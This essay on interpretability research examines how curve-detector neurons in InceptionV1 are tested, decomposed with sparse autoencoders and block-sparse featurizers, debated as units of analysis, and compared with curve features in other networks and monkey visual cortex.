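
Two brief remarks, one by Olah, suggest that the group may have done something like this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that researchers could write the weights for a chunk of a network by hand and "even splice it into a previous network" in place of the original. He was speaking generally, and did not mention the curve circuit at that point or give a result. Neel Nanda, in a reading list for newcomers called *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, credits the curve articles with substituting hand-coded neurons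 into the circuit and comparing performance. He gives no figures either, and has since replaced the list with a newer version. *Curve Circuits* itself describes the comparison as measuring how the two sets of neurons respond to drawn curves.

Olah's 2020 talk did include a test of how a circuit affects the whole network, but that circuit detected dogs' heads rather than curves. When the group removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right. Olah presented this edit and the hand-written curve detectors together when explaining how the group knew it wasn't fooling itself. The edit shows only that a neuron matters to classification, and the hand-written detectors show only that someone could rebuild the neurons.

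Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the curve circuit is not "end-to-end". It ends at neurons that represent curves rather than at the network's final answer, so a match at those neurons provides no direct evidence about classification. A substitution test would provide that evidence.

Such a test would need a baseline, because replacing ten of the 480 neurons in 3b might change accuracy very little whatever the replacements did. A suitable measure would be

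recovery = (accuracy with copy − accuracy without curve detectors) / (original accuracy − accuracy without curve detectors)

Suppose the original network scores 69.0% and the version with the copy scores 68.8%. If removing the curve detectors lowers accuracy to 68.0%, the copy recovers 80% of the loss. If removing them lowers it only to 68.7%, the copy recovers just a third.

The simplest way to remove the neurons for the baseline is to set them to zero. *Causal scrubbing*, which tests explanations by swapping activations between inputs, argues against this because it can put the network in a state it never normally encounters, with unpredictable effects on its performance. Each curve detector is often inactive, but it would be unusual for a whole family to be inactive on a photograph of a bicycle wheel. The alternative is to give the network the curve detectors' activations from a different,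 randomly chosen photograph. These activations are realistic but contain no information about the current image.

The hand-written neurons' activations would also have to be on the right scale, since the weights in 4a were trained to work with the original neurons. A curve detector with perfect tuning could still do badly if it fired at half the usual strength. The Lucent library's copy of InceptionV1, which Gorton had to correct, could cause a similar problem because its error was in a layer that normalizes activations. Anyone attempting the substitution would need the corrected version, or they might blame the hand-written neurons for a fault elsewhere.

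*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* makes this kind of measurement on other circuits. It looks for the connections in AlexNet that each of the network's 1,000 category units needs, by scoring connections on their contribution to the unit and removing those with the lowest scores. A measure called circuit substitution accuracy assesses how well the remaining circuit preserves the unit's function. The median circuit reached 85% of the unpruned score with 5% of the connections. But these circuits keep their trained weights, so they can score well without anyone understanding how they work. A hand-written circuit that scored well would be stronger evidence of understanding.

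Another option would be to train a new network around hand-written neurons. *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing*, a patent document, describes configuring a convolutional network in advance with layers for edges, curve segments and nearly straight contours. If a network built this way classified photographs well, its preset curve detectors would be good enough for the task. They might still differ from InceptionV1's, because later layers could learn to compensate for the detectors' faults.

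### What a working copy proves

The copy shows that the described algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour the group measured. Combining lines and early curves along tangents, with inhibition from opposing curves, can produce neurons that respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do. Because the copy contains only the part of the computation that was clear in the pictures of weights, its similar selectivity makes it harder to argue that this part was small and that the real selectivity came from somewhere else.

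Agreement in outputs does not show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm as the hand-written network, or only that one. A table that stored the response of 3b:379 to every drawing in the test would match the neuron perfectly on those drawings without explaining how the neuron works. *Causal scrubbing* similarly notes that two explanations can produce the same output for every input and still describe different steps. The hand-written network is much better than a table because it has the same sequence of layers as the trained circuit and can respond to new curves.

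Human vision may use a different algorithm for the same task. Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) found evidence that it multiplies the signals from parts of a curve instead of adding them. In their experiments, looking at a wavy line for long enough changed how a slightly different wavy line appeared afterwards. This after-effect became much weaker when they broke the first line into segments of a particular length and spacing. In their simulations, this weakening appeared only if the curve detector multiplied its inputs.

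InceptionV1 adds its inputs, but a sum with a threshold can behave much like a product. The table compares the two for a detector with three inputs, each between 0 and 1.

| Inputs | Sum minus 2, with negatives set to zero | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |

Complete, high-contrast curves would barely distinguish these two detectors. An experimenter would need faint or broken curves to tell them apart, and could easily miss the difference by testing only radius and orientation.

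The main reply to this objection is that the group read the tangent arrangement from InceptionV1's weights, then showed that it was enough to produce the behaviour. A multiplying detector or a table of stored responses may match the outputs, but neither describes the actual weights. The weights and the handwritten copy are therefore stronger evidence together than either would be alone.

I think this reply largely answers the claim that the match is a coincidence. It does less to rule out the possibility that InceptionV1 does something more, because the trained weights contain the tangent arrangement and also a great deal that the group had not explained. The extra weights could make the detectors more robust in photographs, add a weak second function or have little effect.

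### Arclets, a similar design from human vision research

Researchers who study human vision have arrived at a similar design for different reasons. *Constant Curvature Segments as Building Blocks of 2D Shape Representation* (Baker, Garrigan and Kellman, 2020) proposes that people represent an outline as a series of segments of constant curvature. *Constant curvature modeling* (Baker and Kellman, 2021) develops a model of this idea and tests it on people. People found it easier to tell two shapes apart when the shapes differed more in the model's representation.

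Kellman, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, describe how neurons might produce such segments. Their basic unit, the arclet, combines three Gabor filters that lie on the same circle, each tangent to it. If neighbouring filters are a distance d apart and their directions differ by a turning angle τ, the radius of the circle is

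r = d / (2 · sin(τ / 2))

Filters 16 pixels apart with a turning angle of 15 degrees lie on a circle with a radius of about 61 pixels, close to the size that InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to. If the turning angle stays the same, doubling the distance doubles the radius. This helps explain how the model can represent a shape in the same way at any size.

At each of six scales, the model has six turning angles in one direction, six in the other and one of zero for straight lines, which gives 78 combinations. The arclets compete to account for each part of an outline, and the winners describe it. Kellman and colleagues report that these descriptions agree well with human perception, even for shapes with no parts of constant curvature. They tested the model on filled shapes against uniform backgrounds, so their test did not include the textures of ordinary photographs. Neither did the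 comparison of the hand-written curve detectors.

Arclets and the curve detectors of 3b both rely on oriented units placed along the tangents of an arc. Each arclet represents a particular curvature, and arclets are selected through a separate competition. A curve detector in 3b instead responds to a wide range of radii, and the members of its family differ mainly in orientation. The circuit in InceptionV1 also has an intermediate stage of early curve detectors, whereas an arclet combines Gabor filters directly.

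The resemblance makes the tangent rule more plausible as a general way to detect curves. It also makes the hand-written network less surprising, since vision researchers designed detectors on the same principle without reading InceptionV1's weights. A competent engineer could probably have written a working curve detector even if the group had misinterpreted those weights. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the tangent rule must therefore come mainly from its trained weights.

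## Missing orientations and the continuous code behind the neurons

The hand-written network has curve detectors at whatever orientations its author chose, such as every 36 degrees. InceptionV1's detectors are less evenly spaced. The radial tuning curve for 3b shows each neuron's response as a petal, with two large gaps between petals at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Curves at these orientations don't strongly excite any of the ten neurons.

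The gaps weaken the OpenAI group's claim that the family covers every orientation. The group's partial answer was that 3b also contains double-curve neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps. It had reported these neurons in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue for which it studied many neurons for only a few minutes each.

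A double-curve neuron alone is a poor substitute for a missing curve detector. If it fires for curves at 70 and 200 degrees, a later neuron can distinguish the two only if it also receives signals from other neurons, such as ordinary curve detectors with nearby orientations. The layer may therefore represent a missing orientation through a combination of neurons, without one dedicated to it.

### Reading an orientation that no neuron prefers

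Even without double-curve neurons, the ordinary detectors on either side of a gap carry some information about curves inside it. Suppose four neurons prefer 0, 36, 108 and 144 degrees, and the one that should prefer 72 is missing. Each neuron's response falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 degrees:

n_i(θ) = exp(−(θ − θ_i)² / (2 · 24²))

A curve at 72 degrees is 36 degrees from the neurons on either side, so both fire at about a third of their maximum. Now add those two responses and subtract three times the responses of the outer pair:

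s = n_36 + n_108 − 3 · (n_0 + n_144)

| Orientation of curve | Neuron at 36° | Neuron at 108° | Weighted sum s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 54° | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 72° | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 108° | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The sum is large inside the gap and close to zero at the orientations that the neighbouring neurons prefer. It works as a curve detector for the missing orientation, and a neuron in the next layer could compute it with four weights.

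### Gorton's sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for useful combinations of neurons automatically. It takes the vector x, which lists the activations of all the neurons at one image position, and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

Each d_i is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. The number f_i(x) is the strength of feature i at that position, and b is a constant vector. To get each f_i(x), the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and replaces negative results with zero. Training then minimizes

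‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The second term, the L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly, so the autoencoder learns to describe each position with only a few. It can have many more features than the layer has neurons, which allows it to give separate directions to features that share the same neurons.

Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. The one for 3b covered only the 5×5 branch and had 768 features for the branch's 96 neurons. For training data, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, in proportion to their activation. This avoided using most of the computation on positions with small activations, such as those in plain backgrounds, which are the majority. Training covered five billion activations, or about 500 passes through the data.

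Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI group had used. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded most strongly at orientations where no single neuron's response peaked, filling several of the gaps in the radial plot. The autoencoder had learned these features from photographs, so they were not a product of the drawings used to test them.

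Neuron 3b:359, one of the double-curve neurons, contributed mainly to three features. Two each detected a single curve, but the third was another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of the penalty coefficient λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

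A small example shows why a larger penalty coefficient λ could have this effect. Suppose a curve at one of the two orientations produces an activation of 4 in the double-curve neuron and 3 in an ordinary curve detector. With directions of length 1, the autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, for a total penalty of 4λ + 3λ = 7λ. Or it could use a single direction that combines the neurons in the ratio 4:3, with a strength of √(4² + 3²) = 5 and a penalty of 5λ. A curve at the other orientation would excite the double-curve neuron along with a different ordinary detector, so it would get its own combined direction. The larger λ is, the more the autoencoder lowers its total penalty by replacing the ambiguous feature with these two.

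The L1 penalty also tends to shrink activations in general, but that would not explain why the single-curve features grew. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two separate curve features give a sparser description of the layer than one double-curve feature, though it doesn't show that the next layer treats them separately.

Other neurons split in a similar way. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the OpenAI group could not classify, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

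Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents these cases as examples, without systematically testing how typical they are. The plots show only a subset of the new curve features. Gorton also doesn't test how removing the new features affects later layers or classification. This matters because an autoencoder can find a combination of neurons that accurately tracks a missing orientation even if the network makes little use of it.

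### Why the number of curve features is arbitrary

If the autoencoder adds curve detectors to the ten that the group studied, it is unclear how many InceptionV1 has. There may be no definite number, because orientation is continuous.

If a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and an autoencoder has n evenly spaced directions, only one of which can be active at a time, the error is largest for orientations halfway between two directions. There the autoencoder misses sin²(180°/n) of the squared length, which is 9.5% with ten directions, 2.4% with 20 and 0.6% with 40. A larger autoencoder can always reduce this error by adding features with narrower ranges, so the number of features depends on the autoencoder's size and the strength of its penalty.

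Two perpendicular directions would represent the whole circle without error if both could be active at once and take negative values. An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't find this solution because its features can't be negative and its sparsity penalty counts two active directions as two separate features.

Fel and colleagues therefore changed the unit. Their block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks, not the number of active directions:

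x ≈ Σ z_g · D_g (summed over the active blocks g)

D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g contains b coordinates, which may be positive or negative. The method keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero. The length of z_g shows how strongly a feature is present, and its position within the block shows which version of the feature is present. For curves, the length would show a curve's presence and the position would give its orientation. The set of positions that a feature can take is its manifold.

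The version applied to InceptionV1 requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Each coordinate is how far x extends along the corresponding direction, multiplied by a constant that all blocks share.

Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This shows the method can work, but the data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

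The evidence from a real network, the recent image model DINOv3, is more relevant. Blocks allowed a shorter description of its activations than single directions did, partly because specifying which blocks are active takes less information. For example, with 100 blocks of two directions each, picking one block takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while picking any two of the 200 directions takes about 14.3 bits. The descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block.

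In InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block was active for curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features each respond to only a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues conclude that both the neurons and the features split one continuous curve manifold into pieces. The paper comes mostly from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and its authors include Nick Cammarata, who led the original curve studies.

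The block's full coverage is not very strong evidence on its own, because sixteen dimensions are enough to hold ten unrelated curve detectors. How the block arranges the orientations matters more.

### Harmonics and the origin of echoes

To study this arrangement, Fel and colleagues drew curves at orientations all around the circle and recorded the block's output m(θ). The output returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so it can be written as a sum of waves, or harmonics:

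m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (A_ω · cos(ωθ) + B_ω · sin(ωθ)), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

A_ω and B_ω are directions in the block. The first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees and can distinguish a curve from its reverse. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for both. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's output, respectively.

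A neuron that combines the first two harmonics can have an echo. Let t be the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, and suppose its pre-activation is

r(t) = 0.5 · cos t + cos 2t

This gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 at 0 degrees, 0 − 1 = −1 at 90 degrees and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 at 180 degrees. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, leaving a main peak of 1.5 and an echo a third as strong.

Swapping the weights gives cos t + 0.5 · cos 2t, which equals 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 at the same three angles. The main peak is unchanged and the echo disappears, so whether a neuron has an echo can depend on how much of each harmonic it receives. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why some families of early neurons respond equally to a pattern and to the same pattern turned by 180 degrees. The curve neurons of conv2d2 and 3a, which respond only weakly to the reversed curve, would be intermediate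 cases.

The harmonic account also fits the idea that inhibition from opposite detectors removes the echo. In the example, an opposite detector has the pre-activation r(t + 180°) = −0.5 · cos t + cos 2t. Subtracting it gives

r(t) − r(t + 180°) = cos t

The second harmonic cancels exactly. The result is the same at the two peaks if ReLU acts before the subtraction.

The second harmonic probably comes from the line detectors that feed the early curve detectors. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a line detector's response can contain only even harmonics. The network has to compare lines at several positions to tell an arch from a reversed arch, and an early curve detector that does this imperfectly will still respond somewhat to both. Nobody seems to have tested this by tracing the harmonics through the layers.

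Some of the second harmonic is still useful in 3b because it sharpens the tuning. A response of cos t is positive for curves within 90 degrees of the preferred orientation, but cos t + 0.5 · cos 2t is positive only within about 69 degrees.

The second harmonic describes the echo but does not identify its cause, because any response with two peaks half a turn apart has a strong second harmonic by definition. The more substantial claim is that many neurons use the same few harmonics as a shared code. Supporting it would require measuring how much of each harmonic every early curve neuron contains and showing that the neurons combine the same underlying directions.

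### One continuous code or many separate detectors

Harmonics can describe any repeating response, including random noise, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the ones they found were an artefact. They kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with noise of equal strength and passed the result through the same block. Each higher harmonic then held about 0.04% of the variance. The second and third held more than 300 times as much with the real curves, so these harmonics come from the network.

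Ten separate detectors with bell-shaped tuning, rather than a continuous code, would also produce strong low harmonics. If each detector's tuning has a standard deviation of σ, in radians, the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²). The last column of the table shows the result for a standard deviation of 24 degrees, chosen to roughly match the network's raw response.

| Harmonic | Raw response of network | Output of block | First harmonic plus noise | Separate bell-shaped detectors |
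|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 52% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 31% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 13% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 4% |

The separate detectors come fairly close to the raw response, although the real network has somewhat more variance in the third and fourth harmonics. The shares alone therefore can't show whether the layer has one continuous code or a set of overlapping detectors. These are largely two descriptions of the same activity, much as a position on a map can be given as a distance and bearing or as two coordinates. The block also changes what it measures by increasing the first harmonic's share from 44% to 59%.

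Fel and colleagues also argue that a method that looks for single directions should be expected to find narrow curve detectors when the underlying feature is continuous, and they apply this argument to both the original neurons and Gorton's features. The argument is convincing for Gorton's features, because their number and width depend on the autoencoder's settings, but less convincing for the neurons, which were not the output of any such method. InceptionV1 has ten units with these preferences and applies ReLU to each of them separately. If the network stored orientation along other axes, ReLU would cut off different parts of the signal and the next layer would receive a different input.

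The tangent rule gives the continuous view better support. With the cosine weights from the recipe for a hand-written circuit, the total that a later detector of orientation θ receives from the early family at any one position along the curve is

Σ a_β · cos(β − θ) = cos θ · (Σ a_β · cos β) + sin θ · (Σ a_β · sin β)

Here a_β is the activation of the early curve detector with orientation β. The two sums in brackets don't depend on θ, so every later detector receives the same two numbers from the early family at that position, however many early detectors there are. These numbers are the coordinates of the first harmonic, and later detectors differ only in how they combine them. A circuit like this would use separate neurons to carry a continuous quantity, and adding or removing a few neurons would make little difference as long as the rest could still supply the two sums. InceptionV1's actual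 weights are more complicated than a cosine, so they probably pass on higher harmonics too.

Researchers could test whether later layers use the continuous code by setting the block's coordinates to those of an orientation in a gap and leaving the other activations alone. If 4a then responded as it does to a real curve at that orientation, the network would be using the position on the manifold. Fel and colleagues intervened this way in SDXL, an image generator, where moving within a block changed the kind of pretzel or hat in the picture. Their evidence from InceptionV1 consists only of recorded responses.

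They also describe their model of activations as a hypothesis and say that blocks are not a universal unit. But they cite several studies that found continuous structures in language models also, including *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied a counting task.

If the continuous account is right, explaining how the layer represents orientation requires the whole family of curve neurons, not just one. A single neuron can still be a reasonable unit for other purposes. Neuron 3b:379 responds to curves near one orientation whether or not it is part of a larger structure, and the continuous account does not affect the evidence that it has no unrelated second function. The double-curve neurons fit the continuous account better than they fit a list of separate detectors. Each may respond to two parts of the same manifold rather than store two unrelated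 features in superposition.

### The defence of neurons in 2026

In October 2026, four months after the block-sparse study, its co-author Cammarata argued in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and that neurons are a network's natural building blocks. The essay covers InceptionV1, retrained and improved versions of it, and two large language models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3.

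The essay also withdraws claims from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons it seemed to be spread across, and that the group never saw another circuit of this kind. The essay also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata thinks this neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

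Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on problems in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. The original group had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things.

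Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in these models can output negative values. Many of the apparent extra meanings seem to develop from the first one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

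These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a double-curve neuron responds to curves at two orientations, and this same behaviour could count as two related jobs or as a single job with an odd range. Gorton treated it as a mixture to be separated.

Most of the evidence in Cammarata's essay concerns whether a neuron mixes unrelated things. Fel and colleagues found that related things, curves at neighbouring orientations, are spread over many neurons. Each neuron in a layer can be devoted to curves even if no single neuron is enough to represent orientation. The two positions conflict mainly over method. Cammarata wants researchers to study the network's own neurons and connections, whereas a block-sparse featurizer is a second model trained to describe the network.

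Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons on other grounds in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which concerns language models and includes an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and they test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

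Their example is a neuron that fires for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the Gospel author John. These inputs have little in common, so a list of them would make the neuron look polysemantic, but its output has one clear meaning because it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually distributed across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong often requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. The curve family is similar in that several neurons detect curves together and each one remains understandable.

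*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports more measurements from a single language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each piece of text increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

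The emphasis on strong activations may not suit a continuous code. In the example with a gap at 72 degrees, the only neurons that respond to a curve in the gap do so at a third of their maximum. If researchers kept only the strongest few activations at each position in InceptionV1, they might lose the orientations that don't have their own neurons while keeping the rest. Comparing the network's accuracy on both groups of curves before and after removing the weaker activations would test this.

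Other researchers doubt that the case for neurons extends to whole models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needed when all were allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, explaining one prediction involves far more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

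Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic. They argue that even perfect features would not make a one-layer transformer's weights readable, because the features are connected through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, which creates large weights between some features that are never active together. *Media Monitor* reports two broader objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

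The studies of language models can't establish what the curve neurons do, because language-model neurons don't operate on a grid of image positions and the evidence concerns words and facts. But Shone and Dunlap's approach could be applied directly to the double-curve neurons of InceptionV1. If 4a used 3b:359 mainly to build shapes that contain both of its curves, such as circles, the neuron would have one meaning within the network despite its two kinds of input. The better unit of analysis would be a combination of neurons if 4a relied on others to distinguish the two curves.

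## Curve detectors in other networks and in animal brains

Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks, trained on different tasks, develop similar features and connect them through similar circuits. If this universality hypothesis is correct, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are not a peculiarity of how that network was built or trained.

The curve studies are more useful if the hypothesis is true. Researchers could then compile a catalogue of visual features, like a periodic table, and months of work on one circuit would help explain networks nobody has examined. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to choose a few important networks to study and start again whenever newer ones replaced them.

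Curve detectors are a good test of whether universality extends beyond first-layer Gabor filters, because researchers know their circuit in InceptionV1 in enough detail to look for it elsewhere.

### Curve neurons in other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They showed curve neurons from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 alongside those of InceptionV1. They also saw the same low-level features in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

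They called this evidence anecdotal. They did not report how many networks they had examined or how closely a neuron had to match to count.

The Places365 networks are the most informative of these examples because they were trained on different photographs, and networks trained on the same photographs might agree only for that reason. The Places365 networks also show combing, which a curve detector has no obvious need for. Sharing it is therefore better evidence that the networks build their detectors in similar ways than sharing a response to curves, which any useful curve detector must have.

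### Matching neurons and matching circuits

Two neurons can respond to the same photographs and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, whose responses would be strongly correlated because dogs have fur. They wanted researchers to first establish what the neuron in each network detects, then show that the same pattern of weights produces that behavior.

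*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of language models, likewise distinguishes universal features from universal circuits. Even if the features in two networks match perfectly, the circuits that compute them may differ. Arclets, for instance, detect curves without InceptionV1's intermediate stage. If only features are universal, a researcher can use the label "curve detector" across networks, but not the same explanation of how the detectors work.

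The Circuits thread did compare weights for another family of neurons, those that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports such neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers then split the weights leading into these neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 into their two strongest components. In each network, one component responded to fine detail and the other to coarse detail, and their weights were close to mirror images. The method always returns two components, but it doesn't require them to separate fine detail from coarse.

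An equivalent study of curves would test the tangent rule in each network, including the inhibition from opposing curves. Comparing pictures of weights would not be enough, because VGG19 uses only 3×3 windows and needs several layers to do what InceptionV1 does in one 5×5 step. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

### Curve features in vision transformers

Vision transformers are a harder test of universality because they use no convolutions after the first step. They represent each image patch with a vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads and adds to these vectors, partly through attention, which moves information between patches.

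*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examines three such networks. One learned from category labels, one (DINOv2) from images without labels, and one (CLIP) from images paired with text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. Instead of penalizing every active feature, as Gorton did with InceptionV1, they kept only the k strongest:

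z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

Here x is the vector for one patch, z lists the feature strengths, and training determines W_enc and b. The researchers used autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation, and they labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

Some features in the second layer of the label-trained network were curve detectors. Radial tuning curves showed that each responded to a particular angle and that together they covered the full circle of angles.

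This coverage shows that the layer represents orientation, but the layer may not have a fixed family of detectors, because how finely an autoencoder divides orientation depends partly on its settings.

The drawn curves were also much smaller than those in the InceptionV1 studies, because the researchers put a curve in each patch and this network's patches are only 16 pixels wide. The closest counterparts in InceptionV1 may therefore be the tiny-curve neurons of conv2d2 rather than the curve detectors of 3b.

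### The traced path to feature L3#801

The researchers also traced how the label-trained network builds L3#801, a feature in layer 3 that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector, L1#299. Line detectors then feed a curve detector, L2#579, which combines with more line detectors to produce L3#801. This is broadly the same sequence as in InceptionV1.

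In InceptionV1, researchers can read connections from the weights. Here, the researchers estimated them with attribution patching, which approximates what would happen to a later feature if an earlier one fell to its typical value:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

The earlier feature is u, the later one is d, and u′ is the median of u across the dataset. The quantity to be explained, m, is the activation of L3#801. The formula assumes that d changes at a constant rate as u falls. Suppose d = max(0, u − 0.5), with u = 1 and u′ = 0. The formula predicts that d will drop by 1, but d can drop only by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.

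The researchers tested the method on explaining the network's classifications, and it did well. They kept a circuit's features, replaced the rest with their median values, and measured how much of the original output remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the score was 94% for the label-trained network, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. In a separate test, removing a circuit's features reduced the activity of its later features by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. These figures support the method in general but don't measure the accuracy of the path to L3#801.

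A more serious limitation is that the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all patches. This kept the circuits small enough to read but discarded position, which the tangent rule depends on. A network that added up the right lines in the wrong places would produce the same diagram. The published path also does not show whether opposing curves inhibit L3#801, or how attention combines information from neighbouring patches.

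Some of the links may also exist because the residual stream carries features forward from layer to layer. L2#579 could contribute to L3#801 partly because the two are nearly the same feature. When the researchers traced a circuit for Granny Smith apples, the most similar feature in the next layer was always part of the circuit.

Besides L3#801, the researchers found other curve circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP that combine lines at different angles into curves. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that these transformers build curves from lines, despite their different training. The evidence supports a resemblance to InceptionV1's mechanism in the order of the stages, but not in the arrangement within them.

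The result also concerns directions (features) found by an autoencoder rather than single neurons. Volunteers and researchers rated examples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons, and found the features easier to interpret at every layer. Circuits made of neurons preserved only 61% of the label-trained network's output on the same measure. Curve features could therefore be universal even if dedicated curve neurons are not.

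In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compare circuits more systematically, although they do not focus on curves. They train one set of features to describe several layers of two large vision models at once. For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features preserved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features mattered to only one model's circuit, so two networks can represent the same thing and use it differently. Applying this method to curve features would come close to providing the missing comparison.

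### Curvature cells in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists knew of curve-sensitive cells long before anyone studied curve detectors in InceptionV1. In macaque monkeys, visual information passes through a series of areas, starting with V1 and V2. According to *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, V1 cells respond to the orientation of contours. V2 adds cells that respond to orientation whether brightness, colour, motion or depth defines the contour. V4, an intermediate area, has cells selective for how sharply a contour curves and which way the curve faces.

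Much of the evidence about V4 comes from Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor, who recorded 109 cells while showing monkeys 51 simple closed shapes, most of them at several rotations. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, each cell responded to very different shapes, but for most cells, the shapes that produced a response had a similar piece of boundary in one particular place.

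Pasupathy and Connor described this behaviour with two bell curves. For a piece of boundary with curvature c, at angle a around the centre of the shape, the response is proportional to

exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

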